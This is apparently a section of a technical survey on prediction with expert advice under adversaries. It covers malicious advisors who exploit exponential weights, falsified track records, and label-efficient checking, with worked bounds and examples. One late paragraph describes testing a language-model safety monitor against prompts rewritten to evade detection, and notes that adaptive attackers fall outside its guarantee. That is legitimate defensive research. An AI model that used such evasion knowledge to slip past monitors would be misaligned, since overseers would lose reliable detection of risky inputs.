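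The malicious advisor doesn't have to calculate the weights, only to lie after every mistake by the honest advisor and tell the truth after every right answer. The malicious advisor therefore lies in about 40% of rounds, as often as the honest advisor errs. Their mistake counts never differ by more than one, so their records look equally accurate. The harm comes from the timing, because the malicious advisor holds half the weight when lying and only a third when telling the truth.

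The attack depends on the malicious advisor knowing the answers. Etesami and colleagues show that if the advisor has no information about them, its best worst-case strategy is to toss a fair coin each time. Against an honest advisor who is right 60% of the time, a coin-tosser gradually loses all influence.

The attack also does less damage when the honest advisor is better, because the malicious advisor regains trust only when the honest one makes a mistake. If the honest advisor is right 96% of the time, like the best advisor in the running example, who makes 400 mistakes, the same strategy adds about 64 mistakes in 10,000.

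### The most that any strategy can gain

Etesami and colleagues compute the best reactive strategy for a run of any given length by working backwards from the last round. With $n+1$ rounds left, the highest total loss the malicious advisor can cause is

$$V_{n+1}(\rho) = \max\begin{cases}1-\mu+\mu\rho+\mu V_n(g(\rho))+(1-\mu)V_n(\rho)\\(1-\mu)(1-\rho)+(1-\mu)V_n(g^{-1}(\rho))+\mu V_n(\rho),\end{cases}$$

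with $V_0 = 0$. The top line is the value of lying now and the bottom line is the value of telling the truth. The calculation is manageable because the share depends only on how many steps down and up it has taken, not on their order.

Bayraktar and colleagues found no simple formula for the answer. They approximate the recursion by a differential equation and prove that the long-run average can't exceed $1-\mu^2$. For $\mu = 0.6$ this bound is 0.64, well above the 0.44 that their strategy achieves.

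Counting the steps closes the gap for these numbers. An exposed lie at share $\rho$ adds $\rho$ to the excess of the decision-maker's loss over the honest advisor's, and lowers the share to $g(\rho)$. A truth that moves the share back up subtracts $g(\rho)$, so a round trip adds $\rho-g(\rho)$. Starting from 1/2 with $\beta = 1/2$, the possible shares are ..., 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, ..., so no round trip adds more than 1/6.

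The number of round trips is also limited. If the malicious advisor lies in a fraction $q$ of rounds, the share falls in about $\mu q$ of all rounds and rises in about $(1-\mu)(1-q)$. A round trip needs one fall and one rise, so the smaller of these two rates limits how often round trips can occur. This limit is highest when $q = 1-\mu$, where both rates equal $\mu(1-\mu) = 0.24$. The gain is then at most $0.24/6 = 0.04$ per round. Falls that the advisor never reverses add at most 1.26 in total, the one-off gain from constant lying. So no strategy can achieve more than 0.44 in the long run, and lying and then recovering is optimal here.

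Setting $\rho = 1$ and $g(\rho) = 0$ in the formula for the average loss gives the bound of $1-\mu^2$. To reach it, the decision-maker would have to trust the malicious advisor completely at every lie and ignore them completely at every truth. Even coming close to this would require a single mistake to destroy nearly all of an advisor's weight.

### Whether exponential weights can resist

Bayraktar and colleagues conclude from their results that the algorithm "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts". This is true in the narrow sense that, with $\beta$ fixed at 1/2, the extra loss stays at 0.04 per round, which adds up to 40,000 mistakes over a million rounds.

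But they keep the weight factor constant while the run grows without limit, and nobody who followed the standard advice on learning rates would do that. The ordinary regret bound already allows for a lasting loss in this case. Divided by the number of rounds, it permits an extra loss of

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

Over a long run, only the second term remains. With $\beta = 1/2$, $\eta$ is 0.693 and $\eta/8$ is about 0.087, so the ceiling is 0.487. This is much lower than 0.64, although the regret bound is older and holds however either advisor behaves. At this learning rate, $1-\mu^2$ is the lower ceiling only if the honest advisor is right more than about 90% of the time, or less than about 10%.

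The following table gives the long-run average loss for other weight factors, again with $\mu = 0.6$ and equal starting weights.

| Weight factor $\beta$ | Learning rate $\eta$ | Lie, then recover | Ceiling from the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.498 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.440 | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.413 |
| 0.977 | 0.024 | 0.401 | 0.403 |

The last row uses the best learning rate for two advisors and 10,000 decisions. In that row, the reactive strategy adds only about 14 mistakes to the honest advisor's 4,000.

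With a slow learning rate, each exposed lie removes so little trust that an advisor who lies every time causes about 30 extra mistakes before losing all influence, compared with 1.26 at $\beta = 1/2$. By the same step-counting argument, no combination of the two tactics can add more than about 44 mistakes, and the regret bound is 59. So the attack works by exploiting a learning rate that is too high for a long run.

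### A learning rate that shrinks

For runs of unknown length, Bayraktar and colleagues use the standard shrinking rate, which for two advisors is $\eta_t = \sqrt{8\ln 2/t}$ in round $t$. They prove that the average loss then tends to $1-\mu$, the lowest value any rule can guarantee against this opponent. The proof is short. The regret bound for a shrinking rate holds however the malicious advisor behaves, and the honest advisor's expected loss is $(1-\mu)T$, so the decision-maker's expected loss is at most

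$$(1-\mu)T + 2\sqrt{\frac{T\ln 2}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{8}}.$$

For $\mu = 0.6$, this allows 4,118 mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The extra loss per round is at most 0.012 over 10,000 rounds and at most 0.0012 over a million.

The lie-then-recover strategy fails because the two levels of trust move closer together. The difference between them is about $\eta_t/4$, so the strategy gains about $0.06\,\eta_t$ in round $t$, which adds up to 28 mistakes over 10,000 rounds and 283 over a million.

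The result depends on how the decision-maker applies the shrinking rate. They can recompute every weight from the advisor's total loss so far, as $e^{-\eta_t L_{i,t-1}}$, or multiply the old weight by $e^{-\eta_t\ell}$ after each new loss. The two methods are identical when the rate is constant, but not when it shrinks. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, set out the first method and note that it keeps the usual regret guarantee. Bayraktar and colleagues print the second but rely on a regret theorem for the first.

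Under the second version, early mistakes count for more than late ones, and a mistake in round 1 has a hundred times the effect of one in round 10,000. Suppose the malicious advisor tells the truth for the first 3,600 rounds and lies for the remaining 6,400. The trust gained is proportional to $0.4 \times \sqrt{3{,}600} = 24$, and the trust lost is proportional to $0.6 \times (\sqrt{10{,}000} - \sqrt{3{,}600})$, which is also 24. The advisor therefore keeps nearly all the weight until close to the end, and the decision-maker makes about 6,300 mistakes.

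In general, an advisor that tells the truth for a fraction $\mu^2$ of the run and then lies causes an average loss close to $1-\mu^2$ without reacting to anything. The rule therefore lacks the protection that a constant rate gives against fixed schedules.

If the decision-maker recomputes the weights from total losses, the same plan achieves almost nothing. After 3,600 rounds, the honest advisor has made about 1,440 more mistakes than the malicious one. Lying closes this gap by 0.6 mistakes per round, so the two are level by round 6,000. The decision-maker makes almost no mistakes in the first 3,600 rounds, about 2,400 in the next 2,400, and about 1,600 in the last 4,000 while following the honest advisor. The total is roughly 4,000.

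*Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) constructs a sequence of losses on which step-by-step updating has regret of at least a sixth of the number of rounds. *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* (Fang, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) fixes this weakness by mixing a little of the starting weights back in at every step, so that no advisor falls too far behind to recover.

The adversary also has no lasting gain if the decision-maker can choose the best possible rule. *Prediction against a limited adversary* (Bayraktar, Ekren and Zhang, 2020) studies a game in which both sides know every advisor's accuracy. In each round, the adversary picks one advisor and decides whether that advisor will be right. Even though the adversary can switch advisors every round, regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

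### More than two advisors

Etesami and colleagues also simulated four honest advisors and one malicious one, all starting with equal weight. They compared this with a simpler model that replaced the four honest advisors with a single one, which had their average accuracy and started with 80% of the weight. When all four honest advisors were right half the time, the two models produced very similar losses over 100 simulated runs.

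The match was worse when the four had accuracies of 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%, which have the same average. The authors suggest that two advisors approximate such a mixed group poorly. The regret bound explains why the difference must be large over a long run, because the best honest advisor matters more than the average one. At their learning rate of 1, the bound limits the average loss to 0.425, since one advisor errs only 30% of the time, whereas the stand-in errs half the time.

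A small starting share of the weight gives little protection when the learning rate is high. In the running example, a malicious advisor starts with 1/16 of the weight. Suppose a single stand-in with 60% accuracy represents the other 15 advisors, and each mistake halves an advisor's weight. If the malicious advisor tells the truth until the stand-in has made four mistakes, which takes about ten rounds on average, it will hold just over half the weight and can start lying.

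## Advisors whose track records are falsified

The malicious advisor in the previous section earned trust with good advice and lost some of it with each exposed lie. This no longer holds if someone can falsify the scores, for example through accomplices who submit false ratings. The decision-maker still sees a score for every advisor after every decision, but not the true losses, and some of the scores are false.

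### The model

Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu (2025), in *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, let an attacker choose both the true losses and the recorded ones, within two limits. One of the $K$ advisors never makes a true mistake, and the attacker can change no advisor's record by more than $C$ in total. If $\ell_{k,t}$ is advisor $k$'s true loss in round $t$ and $\tilde\ell_{k,t}$ is the recorded loss, then for every $k$

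$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |\ell_{k,t}-\tilde\ell_{k,t}| \le C.$$

For yes/no scores, $C$ is the number of scores per advisor that the attacker can flip. With 16 advisors and $C = 100$, the attacker can record 100 false mistakes against the perfect advisor and hide 100 real mistakes by each of the other 15.

### Why a good recorded score is not enough

The usual regret bound for exponential weights still holds for the recorded scores. But if $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of following advisor $k$ in round $t$, the true loss has a second part:

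$$\sum_{t,k} p_{k,t}\,\ell_{k,t} = \sum_{t,k} p_{k,t}\,\tilde\ell_{k,t} + \sum_{t,k} p_{k,t}\,(\ell_{k,t}-\tilde\ell_{k,t}).$$

No single record is off by more than $C$, but the last sum can be much larger than $C$. This can happen when the decision-maker follows one advisor while its mistakes are hidden, then switches to another whose mistakes are hidden next.

Here is such an attack on exponential weights with a learning rate of 1, adapted from a construction by Papagiannis and colleagues:

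1. The attacker records 100 false mistakes against the perfect advisor, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-100}$.
2. The other 15 advisors make some real, recorded mistakes, staggered so that their totals are 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 84. The leader now holds more than 99% of the weight.
3. The leader makes 100 mistakes, and the attacker records them all as right answers. The weights don't move, so the decision-maker makes about 100 mistakes too.
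4. The leader then errs openly and loses its weight. The next advisor takes over and repeats step 3.

By the time all 15 have had a turn, the decision-maker has made about 1,600 mistakes, although one advisor was right every time. The recorded scores show only about 110 mistakes for the decision-maker and 100 for the best advisor, so the recorded regret is about 10.

Papagiannis and colleagues prove that exponential weights with a constant learning rate can have a true loss of order $C^2/\log K$, while the best possible method has a true loss of only order $C\log K$. With $C = 100$ and $K = 16$, these are about 3,600 and 277, using natural logarithms and leaving out constants. These numbers only illustrate the orders, because the proof of the $C^2/\log K$ result requires at least $C$ advisors. The attack uses up one advisor per turn, so with 16 advisors it runs out after 15 turns.

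### The best achievable rate

To reach the rate of $C\log K$, Papagiannis and colleagues use a relative of halving. The decision-maker removes an advisor once its recorded mistakes exceed $C$, and follows one of the remaining advisors at random, each with equal probability. The perfect advisor always stays, because the attacker can't record more than $C$ false mistakes against it. Any other advisor can make about $2C$ true mistakes before removal, half of them recorded and half hidden. The expected number of true mistakes by the decision-maker is at most

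$$(2C+1)\ln K + 2C,$$

which is 757 in the example.

This rule does better than exponential weights with a high learning rate because a small lead in the recorded scores earns an advisor no extra trust. While all 16 advisors remain, 200 mistakes by one of them lead to only 12.5 expected mistakes by the decision-maker. If the advisors go bad one at a time, the attacker gains about $2C/16$ from the first, $2C/15$ from the next, and so on, for a total of roughly $2C\ln K$.

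No method can improve on this order. Suppose that for 100 rounds a random half of the 16 advisors are wrong every time, but the attacker gives everyone perfect scores. The decision-maker cannot tell the halves apart and makes at least 50 mistakes on average. For the next 100 rounds, the attacker reveals the mistakes of those eight advisors and hides the mistakes of a random half of the other eight. After four such phases, only one advisor has never been wrong, and the decision-maker has made at least 200 mistakes on average. The attacker has hidden at most 100 mistakes by any one advisor. So the best possible guarantee for this example lies between 200 and 757.

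### A lower learning rate

Exponential weights can reach the same order with a lower learning rate. Sima, Papagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Online Learning with Adversarially Corrupted Experts*, prove that for any learning rate $\eta$ the true loss is at most of order

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta C\tilde L + C\ln K,$$

where $\tilde L$ is the lowest recorded total of any advisor. It can't exceed $C$, because the perfect advisor's recorded total doesn't.

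The new part of the proof deals with the hidden mistakes. Let $s_k$ be the largest vote share that advisor $k$ ever holds. Hiding this advisor's mistakes costs the decision-maker at most $C s_k$, so the total from all advisors is at most $C\sum_k s_k$. In the attack above, 15 advisors hold nearly all the weight in turn, and the sum of their peak shares is close to 15. Sima and colleagues show that

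$$\sum_k s_k \le 1 + \ln K + \eta\tilde L.$$

They order the advisors by when each reaches its peak share and add up the weights the advisors have at those moments. They then remove these weights from the sum one at a time, in the same order. Because weights never rise, an advisor's peak share is at most its weight's fraction of the sum remaining just before its removal. By the inequality $x \le -\ln(1-x)$, that fraction is at most the drop in the logarithm of the sum when the weight is removed. The logarithm starts no higher than about $\ln K$ and can't fall below $-\eta\tilde L$, the logarithm of the smallest weight that the advisor with the best record can have, so the drops add up to at most $\ln K + \eta\tilde L$.

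With $\eta = 1$ and $\tilde L = 100$, this limit is 104, which is useless for 16 advisors. With $\eta = 1/C = 0.01$, it is 4.8. At this rate, 100 false mistakes divide the perfect advisor's weight by only 2.7, so that advisor never falls far behind. The whole bound is then of order $C\log K$. With the constants from the proof, it is about 856 mistakes, slightly more than for elimination. A rate of $\eta = 0.047$, which suits 10,000 decisions with honest scores, gives a bound of about 1,010 mistakes.

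### When nobody knows how much tampering there is

Both methods require the value of $C$, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. Sima and colleagues solve this with a guess-and-double method. The decision-maker starts with a guess of 1 and uses the learning rate 1/guess. Whenever the lowest recorded total reaches twice the guess, that total becomes the new guess, and the decision-maker resets all weights to 1 and continues at the lower rate. With $C = 100$, the guess changes at most six times, when the lowest total reaches 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

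The guess can stay far below $C$ if the attacker hides mistakes but records few false mistakes against the perfect advisor. This is harmless because the term $\eta C\tilde L$ is then small even at a high learning rate. Only damage to the best record calls for a lower rate, and the decision-maker can see that damage.

The guarantee is of order $C\log C\log K$, and Sima and colleagues suspect that a better proof could remove the factor $\log C$. It is of little use for $K = 16$ advisors and $C = 100$, because hidden mistakes can add at most $KC = 1{,}600$ to the loss and $C\log C\log K$ is already about 1,280 before constants. With 1,000 advisors and the same $C$, $KC$ is 100,000 and $C\log C\log K$ is about 3,200.

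Lowering the learning rate gradually as recorded mistakes accumulate avoids resetting the weights and losing everything learned so far, but Sima and colleagues prove that it can't match the guess-and-double method. For any exponent $\beta$ between 1 and 1.5, and any rule that sets the rate from past scores, there is a level of tampering $C$ at which the attacker can force a true loss of order $C^\beta$. This is worse than $C\log K$ when the number of advisors $K$ is comparable to some power of $C$.

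In the proof, the attacker first marks advisor 1 wrong from round 1 onwards, advisor 2 from round 2, and so on. If the learning rate is low, the decision-maker keeps following advisors who have already been marked wrong, and the attacker makes those advisors actually wrong. If the rate is high, the marks create wide gaps between the advisors' weights, and the attacker can then hide the mistakes of one leading advisor after another, as in the attack above. Resetting the weights at that point closes the gaps, but lowering the rate does not.

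Sima and colleagues present this as a limit on every adaptive schedule, but their proof covers only weights updated step by step. If the weights are instead recomputed from total losses, lowering the rate also shrinks the old gaps. The proof doesn't show whether that version could match guess-and-double.

They also simulated the attack with 16 to 4,096 advisors over 20,000 rounds. With a gradually falling rate, true loss grew roughly as $C^{1.44}$, compared with roughly $C^{1.03}$ for guess-and-double and $C^{1.07}$ for a rate based on the true $C$. Because they built the attack to defeat gradual schedules, the simulation measures how bad the worst case is but doesn't estimate how often it would arise.

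All these guarantees weaken if no advisor is perfect. If the best advisor makes $L^*$ true mistakes and the decision-maker knows both $C$ and $L^*$, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C(C+L^*)\ln K} + C\ln K$. If the best advisor makes 400 mistakes, this is about 650, ignoring constant factors. If the decision-maker knows neither $C$ nor $L^*$, the bound for guess-and-double exceeds 10,000 in the running example, so it guarantees nothing.

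### When one false answer key grades everyone

Much of the attacker's power comes from tampering with different advisors' scores at different times. Amir and colleagues limit this by taking the largest change to any advisor's score in each round and requiring these changes to add up to at most $C$ over all rounds. Hidden mistakes then add up to at most $C$, whomever the decision-maker follows, and the true regret exceeds the recorded regret by at most $2C$. With $C = 100$, the usual bound of 118 for the running example becomes 318, even if no advisor is perfect. The attack with 15 successive leaders would need a $C$ of about 1,600.

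The right measure depends on how the scores are produced. If a single answer key grades all 16 advisors, as in the running example, falsifying 100 answers uses a budget of 100 on either measure. Flipping only one advisor's score would reveal the falsification, because two advisors who both said yes would have different scores on the same question. The harder model fits advisors who work on separate cases or whose clients rate them separately.

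Amir and colleagues also assume that the true losses are random, with a fixed gap $\Delta$ between the average losses of the best advisor and the next best. They prove that exponential weights, recomputed from total losses with a decreasing learning rate, then has regret of order $\log K/\Delta + C$. The method doesn't require knowing $C$ or $\Delta$, and the bound doesn't grow with the length of the run. A simpler version for a known gap has a bound of $4\ln K/\Delta + 4C$, or 622 for a gap of 0.05. The ordinary bound plus $2C$ is lower for runs of up to about 130,000 decisions.

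Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, argues that when someone corrupts the advisors' predictions rather than their scores, the resulting mistakes are real and regret should count them. By that measure, the same decreasing learning rate has regret of order $\log K/\Delta + \sqrt{C\log K/\Delta}$, which grows only with the square root of the tampering $C$. If only the scores are false, regret unavoidably grows linearly with $C$.

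An answer key with random errors needs another approach, because the number of errors grows with the length of the run. In *Robust Online Classification*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2023) compare advisors in pairs. In the version that Papagiannis and colleagues use, an advisor gets a penalty mark each time it disagrees with a rival whose record is at least as good, and its score is the most marks it has received from disagreeing with any one rival. A perfect advisor gets few marks, because its record soon becomes better than that of any rival it often disagrees with.

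If the errors are independent and each has a probability of at most $\gamma$, these new scores satisfy the model's conditions with

$$C \le \frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{(1-2\gamma)^2}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 16 advisors, $\gamma = 0.2$ and 95% confidence, this is about 32, however long the run. Papagiannis and colleagues use this to prove a limit on true mistakes that doesn't grow with the run, even if the decision-maker doesn't know $\gamma$.

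### What a trusted check would add

Papagiannis, Sima, Amir and their co-authors don't give the decision-maker any trusted checks. If one advisor is perfect, such checks would help a great deal, because a single verified mistake rules out an advisor no matter how much tampering there is.

The decision-maker can ignore the recorded scores, follow a random remaining advisor, and check each decision with probability 5%. Each check removes every advisor who was wrong. The fraction removed equals the chance that the decision-maker erred in that round, and over all checks these fractions add up to at most $\ln 16 \approx 2.8$. Since the decision-maker checks one round in 20 on average, the expected total number of mistakes is at most 20 times that, or about 55. This method takes about 500 checks, and the bound holds for any $C$. By the four-phase argument above, no method that relies on the recorded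 scores alone can guarantee as few mistakes once $C$ reaches 28.

When no advisor is perfect, a check only helps to estimate an advisor's accuracy. Research on checks against false scores has concentrated on bandit problems, in which the decision-maker sees only the score of the option they chose. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a small amount of tampering, of order $\log T$, can ruin any method whose regret is normally of order $\log T$. Its simplest defence is to verify every score during a trial period, commit to the best option and ignore all later scores. This restores regret of order $\log T$ against any amount of tampering, and the number of checks needed is of the same order.

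That result assumes fixed gaps between the options and no hard limit on checks. Rangi and colleagues prove that with at most $B$ checks and unlimited tampering, regret on some set of $K$ options is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$, because the gaps can be too small for $B$ checks to detect. For 16 options, 10,000 decisions and 500 checks, this bound is about 1,800, ignoring constant factors.

Not knowing $C$ can also do more harm in bandit problems. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who sees each choice before changing its score. The part of the paper's regret bound due to tampering rises from order $KC$ when $C$ is known to $KC^2$ when it is unknown, whereas guess-and-double adds only a factor of $\log C$.

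Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, finds that when tampering is heavy, a team of decision-makers can identify the best option with on the order of $K\log(\cdot)/\Delta^2$ checks. With $K = 16$ options and a gap of $\Delta = 0.05$, $K/\Delta^2$ is 6,400 before the logarithm, far above a budget of 500. But a check in a bandit problem grades only one option, while each check in the running example grades all 16 advisors, so the corresponding figure is $1/\Delta^2 = 400$.

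## A fixed number of checks made after the decision

So far, the decision-maker has seen a score for every advisor after every question, even if some of the scores were false. Here the decision-maker still hears all 16 advisors on all 10,000 questions but learns the right answer to only 500 of them, each time after acting. *Some Label Efficient Learning Results* (Helmbold and Panizza, 1997) introduced this problem, which the literature calls label-efficient prediction. It was motivated by tasks such as sorting web documents, where a program can easily collect the documents but a person has to read each one to label it.

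### When one advisor is perfect

Helmbold and Panizza assume that one advisor is perfect. As in halving, the decision-maker keeps a list of the advisors who have not been wrong on any checked question and follows the majority of the list. If everyone on the list agrees, the answer must be right, so there is no need to check it. If the decision-maker checks every question that splits the list, each check removes at least one advisor. With 16 advisors, this takes at most 15 checks, and the decision-maker makes at most four mistakes. The random checking in the previous section used about 500 checks and allowed 55 mistakes.

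The budget becomes tight when there are more advisors than checks. Suppose the decision-maker has five checks for the 16 advisors. An opponent can divide the run into 15 stretches of about 667 questions and have a different advisor contradict everyone else in each stretch. The opponent picks one of these 15 dissenters at random to be the perfect advisor. Five checks reach at most a third of the stretches, so with probability at least 2/3 the decision-maker never checks the perfect advisor's stretch and gets every question in it wrong. The average is therefore at least 444 mistakes. In general, an opponent can force at least $2T/(9m)$ expected mistakes on a decision-maker who follows the majority and has $m$ checks, as long as $m$ is no more than a third of the number of advisors.

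Clones can create this shortage. If 1,000 clones join the 16 advisors, checking every split could take 1,015 checks, twice the budget. The decision-maker can instead check each split question with probability 5%, which takes at most 500 checks on average. It then makes about 20 mistakes for every one it catches. Each mistake it catches at least halves the list, so it can expect at most $20\log_2 1{,}016 \approx 200$ mistakes.

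Helmbold and Panizza solve the game with a strict limit on checks by working backwards from the last question. The timing of the checks has to be random. Suppose there are three advisors, one of them perfect, and the decision-maker can make only one check in 10,000 questions. The opponent can split the advisors two to one every time. If the decision-maker checks the first question, the opponent lets the majority be right, which removes only one advisor. The other two can then contradict each other on the remaining 9,999 questions, which leads to about 5,000 mistakes. Scheduling the check for a later question is no better, because the opponent can make the majority wrong until then.

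The best plan is to check a split question with probability $2/(t+1)$ when $t$ questions remain. This probability is about 1 in 5,000 at the start and rises towards the end. Under this plan, the opponent can cause at most 3,333 mistakes on average, not counting the checked question.

### Random checks when every advisor errs

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, dropped the assumption of a perfect advisor. In their method, each round goes like this:

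1. The decision-maker picks an advisor at random, in proportion to weight, and follows its recommendation.
2. The decision-maker flips a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon = m/T$.
3. On heads, the decision-maker checks the answer, divides every advisor's loss $\ell$ by $\varepsilon$, and multiplies that advisor's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell/\varepsilon}$. On tails, the weights stay the same.

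The division in step 3 is called inverse-probability weighting. In the running example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, so each mistake that a check finds counts as 20. The estimated loss is $\ell/\varepsilon$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so on average it equals the true loss $\ell$. If an advisor makes 400 mistakes, checks find about 20 of them, which gives an estimate of about 400. The estimate is typically off by about 87 because of chance.

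The proof in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book follows the total weight $W$, as in the case where every outcome is revealed. Write $\tilde p_t$ for the weighted average of the advisors' estimated losses in round $t$. The inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$ gives

$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} \le -\eta\tilde p_t + \frac{\eta^2}{2\varepsilon}\,\tilde p_t.$$

The last term is there because an estimate can be as large as $1/\varepsilon$, so its square can be $1/\varepsilon$ times the estimate itself. Now add up the rounds, compare the result with the best advisor's final weight, and average over the coin flips, which turns the estimates back into true losses:

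$$\bar L_T - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The best learning rate is $\eta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon\ln N/T}$, and the bound becomes

$$\bar L_T - L^* \le T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{m}}.$$

With 16 advisors, 10,000 questions and 500 checks, this is 1,053 extra mistakes, compared with 118 when the decision-maker sees every outcome. Each mistake that a check finds reduces the weight of the advisor who made it by 10%.

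A slightly different argument halves the bound. Because the checking probability never changes, the checked questions are a random sample of all the questions. Exponential weights has regret of at most $\sqrt{500\ln 16/2} \approx 26$ on 500 fully revealed questions, and each checked question represents 20 in the full run, so the expected regret over the full run is at most 527. The decision-maker has to roughly double the learning rate to get this guarantee. Checking one twentieth of the answers, rather than all of them, multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

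The same scaling applies to the bound for a good best advisor, which becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2L^*T\ln N}{m}} + \frac{T\ln N}{m}.$$

If the decision-maker knows that the best advisor makes 400 mistakes and tunes the learning rate to that number, the regret is at most 266 instead of 50.

Regret per question depends on the number of checks, not the length of the run. With 500 checks, it is at most 5.3 percentage points, whether there are 10,000 questions or ten million. Lowering this limit to one point would take about 13,900 checks. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also show that the average regret can tend to zero even if the number of checks grows only a little faster than $\log T \log\log T$.

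The decision-maker may also want to avoid switching advisors often. In a variant that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call "lazy", the decision-maker draws a new advisor only after a check and otherwise keeps the current one, so there is at most one switch per check. This variant has the same expected bound as long as the opponent fixes all the answers and advice in advance.

### Why cleverer timing doesn't help in the worst case

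Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove a lower bound using two advisors, one who always says yes and one who always says no. A hidden coin flip decides whether yes is right slightly more than half the time or slightly less, by a margin of $1/(4\sqrt m)$. Given that margin, chance settles each answer independently. After $m$ checks, any guess about which way the answers lean is still wrong with probability at least 0.28. Choosing the wrong side adds $1/(2\sqrt m)$ mistakes per question on average, so the expected regret is at least

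$$0.14\,\frac{T}{\sqrt m}.$$

All the answers follow the same odds, so any 500 checks give the same amount of information, however the decision-maker picks the questions.

For $N$ advisors, the proof uses $\log_2 N$ topics, each with its own hidden lean, and one advisor for every combination of leans. With 16 advisors there are four topics, so 500 checks come to about 125 per topic. The lower bound is of order $T\sqrt{\log N/m}$, the same as the upper bound, so in the worst case no rule can improve on coin-flipping by more than a constant factor.

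That constant could be large. In the running example, the two-advisor bound is only 63 mistakes, less than the 88 that pure noise causes even when every outcome is revealed. The rate is more informative. Halving the worst-case regret takes four times as many checks. The limit is lower on easier sequences. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) proves a lower bound that shrinks as the losses become less variable.

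Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, also find that adaptive checking can't beat a fixed random rate in the worst case. In their version, the decision-maker must choose between answering a question and checking it, so each check uses up a chance to answer. If a check costs as much as a mistake, the quantity to minimise is roughly $T\sqrt{2\ln N/m} + m$. In the running example the minimum is at about 518 checks, close to the budget of 500. In general, the best number of checks and the regret both grow as $T^{2/3}$, and Skalse and colleagues show that no method can achieve a lower rate in their setting. (The results change again if a check reveals the best action before the decision-maker acts, the case in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024).)

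They tested their method on safety monitoring for language models. A small classifier sorted prompts into a safe category or one of 13 kinds of risk. It was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade detection. The "advisors" were thresholds that determined how many categories to list as possible answers. With about 5% of prompts checked, the lists were only somewhat longer than those of an equally reliable method that received the right answer for every prompt. On the evasive prompts, lists of about three categories included the right one 72% of the time, counting every checked prompt as a failure. The guarantee assumes that the whole stream of prompts is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who adjust their prompts in response to the monitor's behaviour.

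### Checking when advisors disagree

Many random checks fall on questions that all the advisors answer the same way, so they don't help distinguish good advisors from bad ones. Castro and colleagues instead let the probability of a check depend on the vote share. For each round, they look for the lowest probability that preserves the regret bound that holds when every outcome is revealed.

The calculation is simplest with a perfect advisor. Suppose a list of $N$ advisors splits, and the minority's share is $r$. If the majority is wrong, the decision-maker makes a mistake, and a check would cut the list to $rN$. Halving allows $\log_2 N$ mistakes in total. To stay within that limit on average, the checking probability $q$ must satisfy

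$$1 + q\log_2(rN) + (1-q)\log_2 N \le \log_2 N,$$

which simplifies to

$$q \ge -\frac{1}{\log_2 r}.$$

If the majority is right, the decision-maker loses nothing by not checking. When one advisor contradicts 15 others, the formula gives a 1/4 probability of checking. If that advisor is right every time, the decision-maker makes four mistakes on average, up to and including the first check, which equals the worst case for halving.

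Helmbold and Panizza had already proposed a rule of this type in 1997. For a limit of four mistakes, their probabilities are 1/2 for an 8–8 split, 1/3 for 12–4 and 1/5 for 15–1. These are lower than Castro and colleagues' probabilities because Helmbold and Panizza don't count mistakes on checked questions.

If no advisor is perfect, the saving comes from slack in the usual proof. Hoeffding's lemma allows a cost of $\eta/8$ per round for overreacting to mistakes. If answers have vote shares of $x$ and $1-x$, the actual cost at a low learning rate is about $\eta x(1-x)/2$, which reaches $\eta/8$ only when the vote is evenly split. Checking with probability $q$, and dividing the losses by $q$, raises the cost to

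$$\frac{\eta x(1-x)}{2q}.$$

Setting this equal to $\eta/8$ gives $q = 4x(1-x)$. Castro and colleagues prove that $4x(1-x) + \eta/3$, capped at 1, is always enough.

The table gives the checking probabilities for 16 advisors with equal weights. The last column uses the learning rate of 0.047 from the running example.

| Split | With a perfect advisor | Without one, $4x(1-x)$ | Without one, including $\eta/3$ |
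|---|---|---|---|
| 8–8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12–4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 15–1 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 16–0 | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |

This rule keeps expected regret below 118 however the advisors behave, but it doesn't limit the number of checks. If the vote splits evenly on every question, the decision-maker checks all 10,000. This is unavoidable, because the lower bound for random checks implies that keeping worst-case regret to the order of $\sqrt T$ takes a number of checks proportional to $T$.

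The saving appears when one advisor is clearly the best. Suppose that in every round this advisor's expected loss is lower than anyone else's by at least $\Delta$. The decision-maker checks often at first, until this advisor holds nearly all the weight. After that, the vote is almost always one-sided and the checking probability stays close to its minimum. Castro and colleagues show that the expected number of checks is at most

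$$\frac{50}{\eta\Delta^2}\ln\frac{N\ln T}{\eta} + 3\eta T + 1.$$

With the usual learning rate, this is of order $\sqrt T/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithms. The best advisor doesn't have to lead from the start if it pulls ahead early enough.

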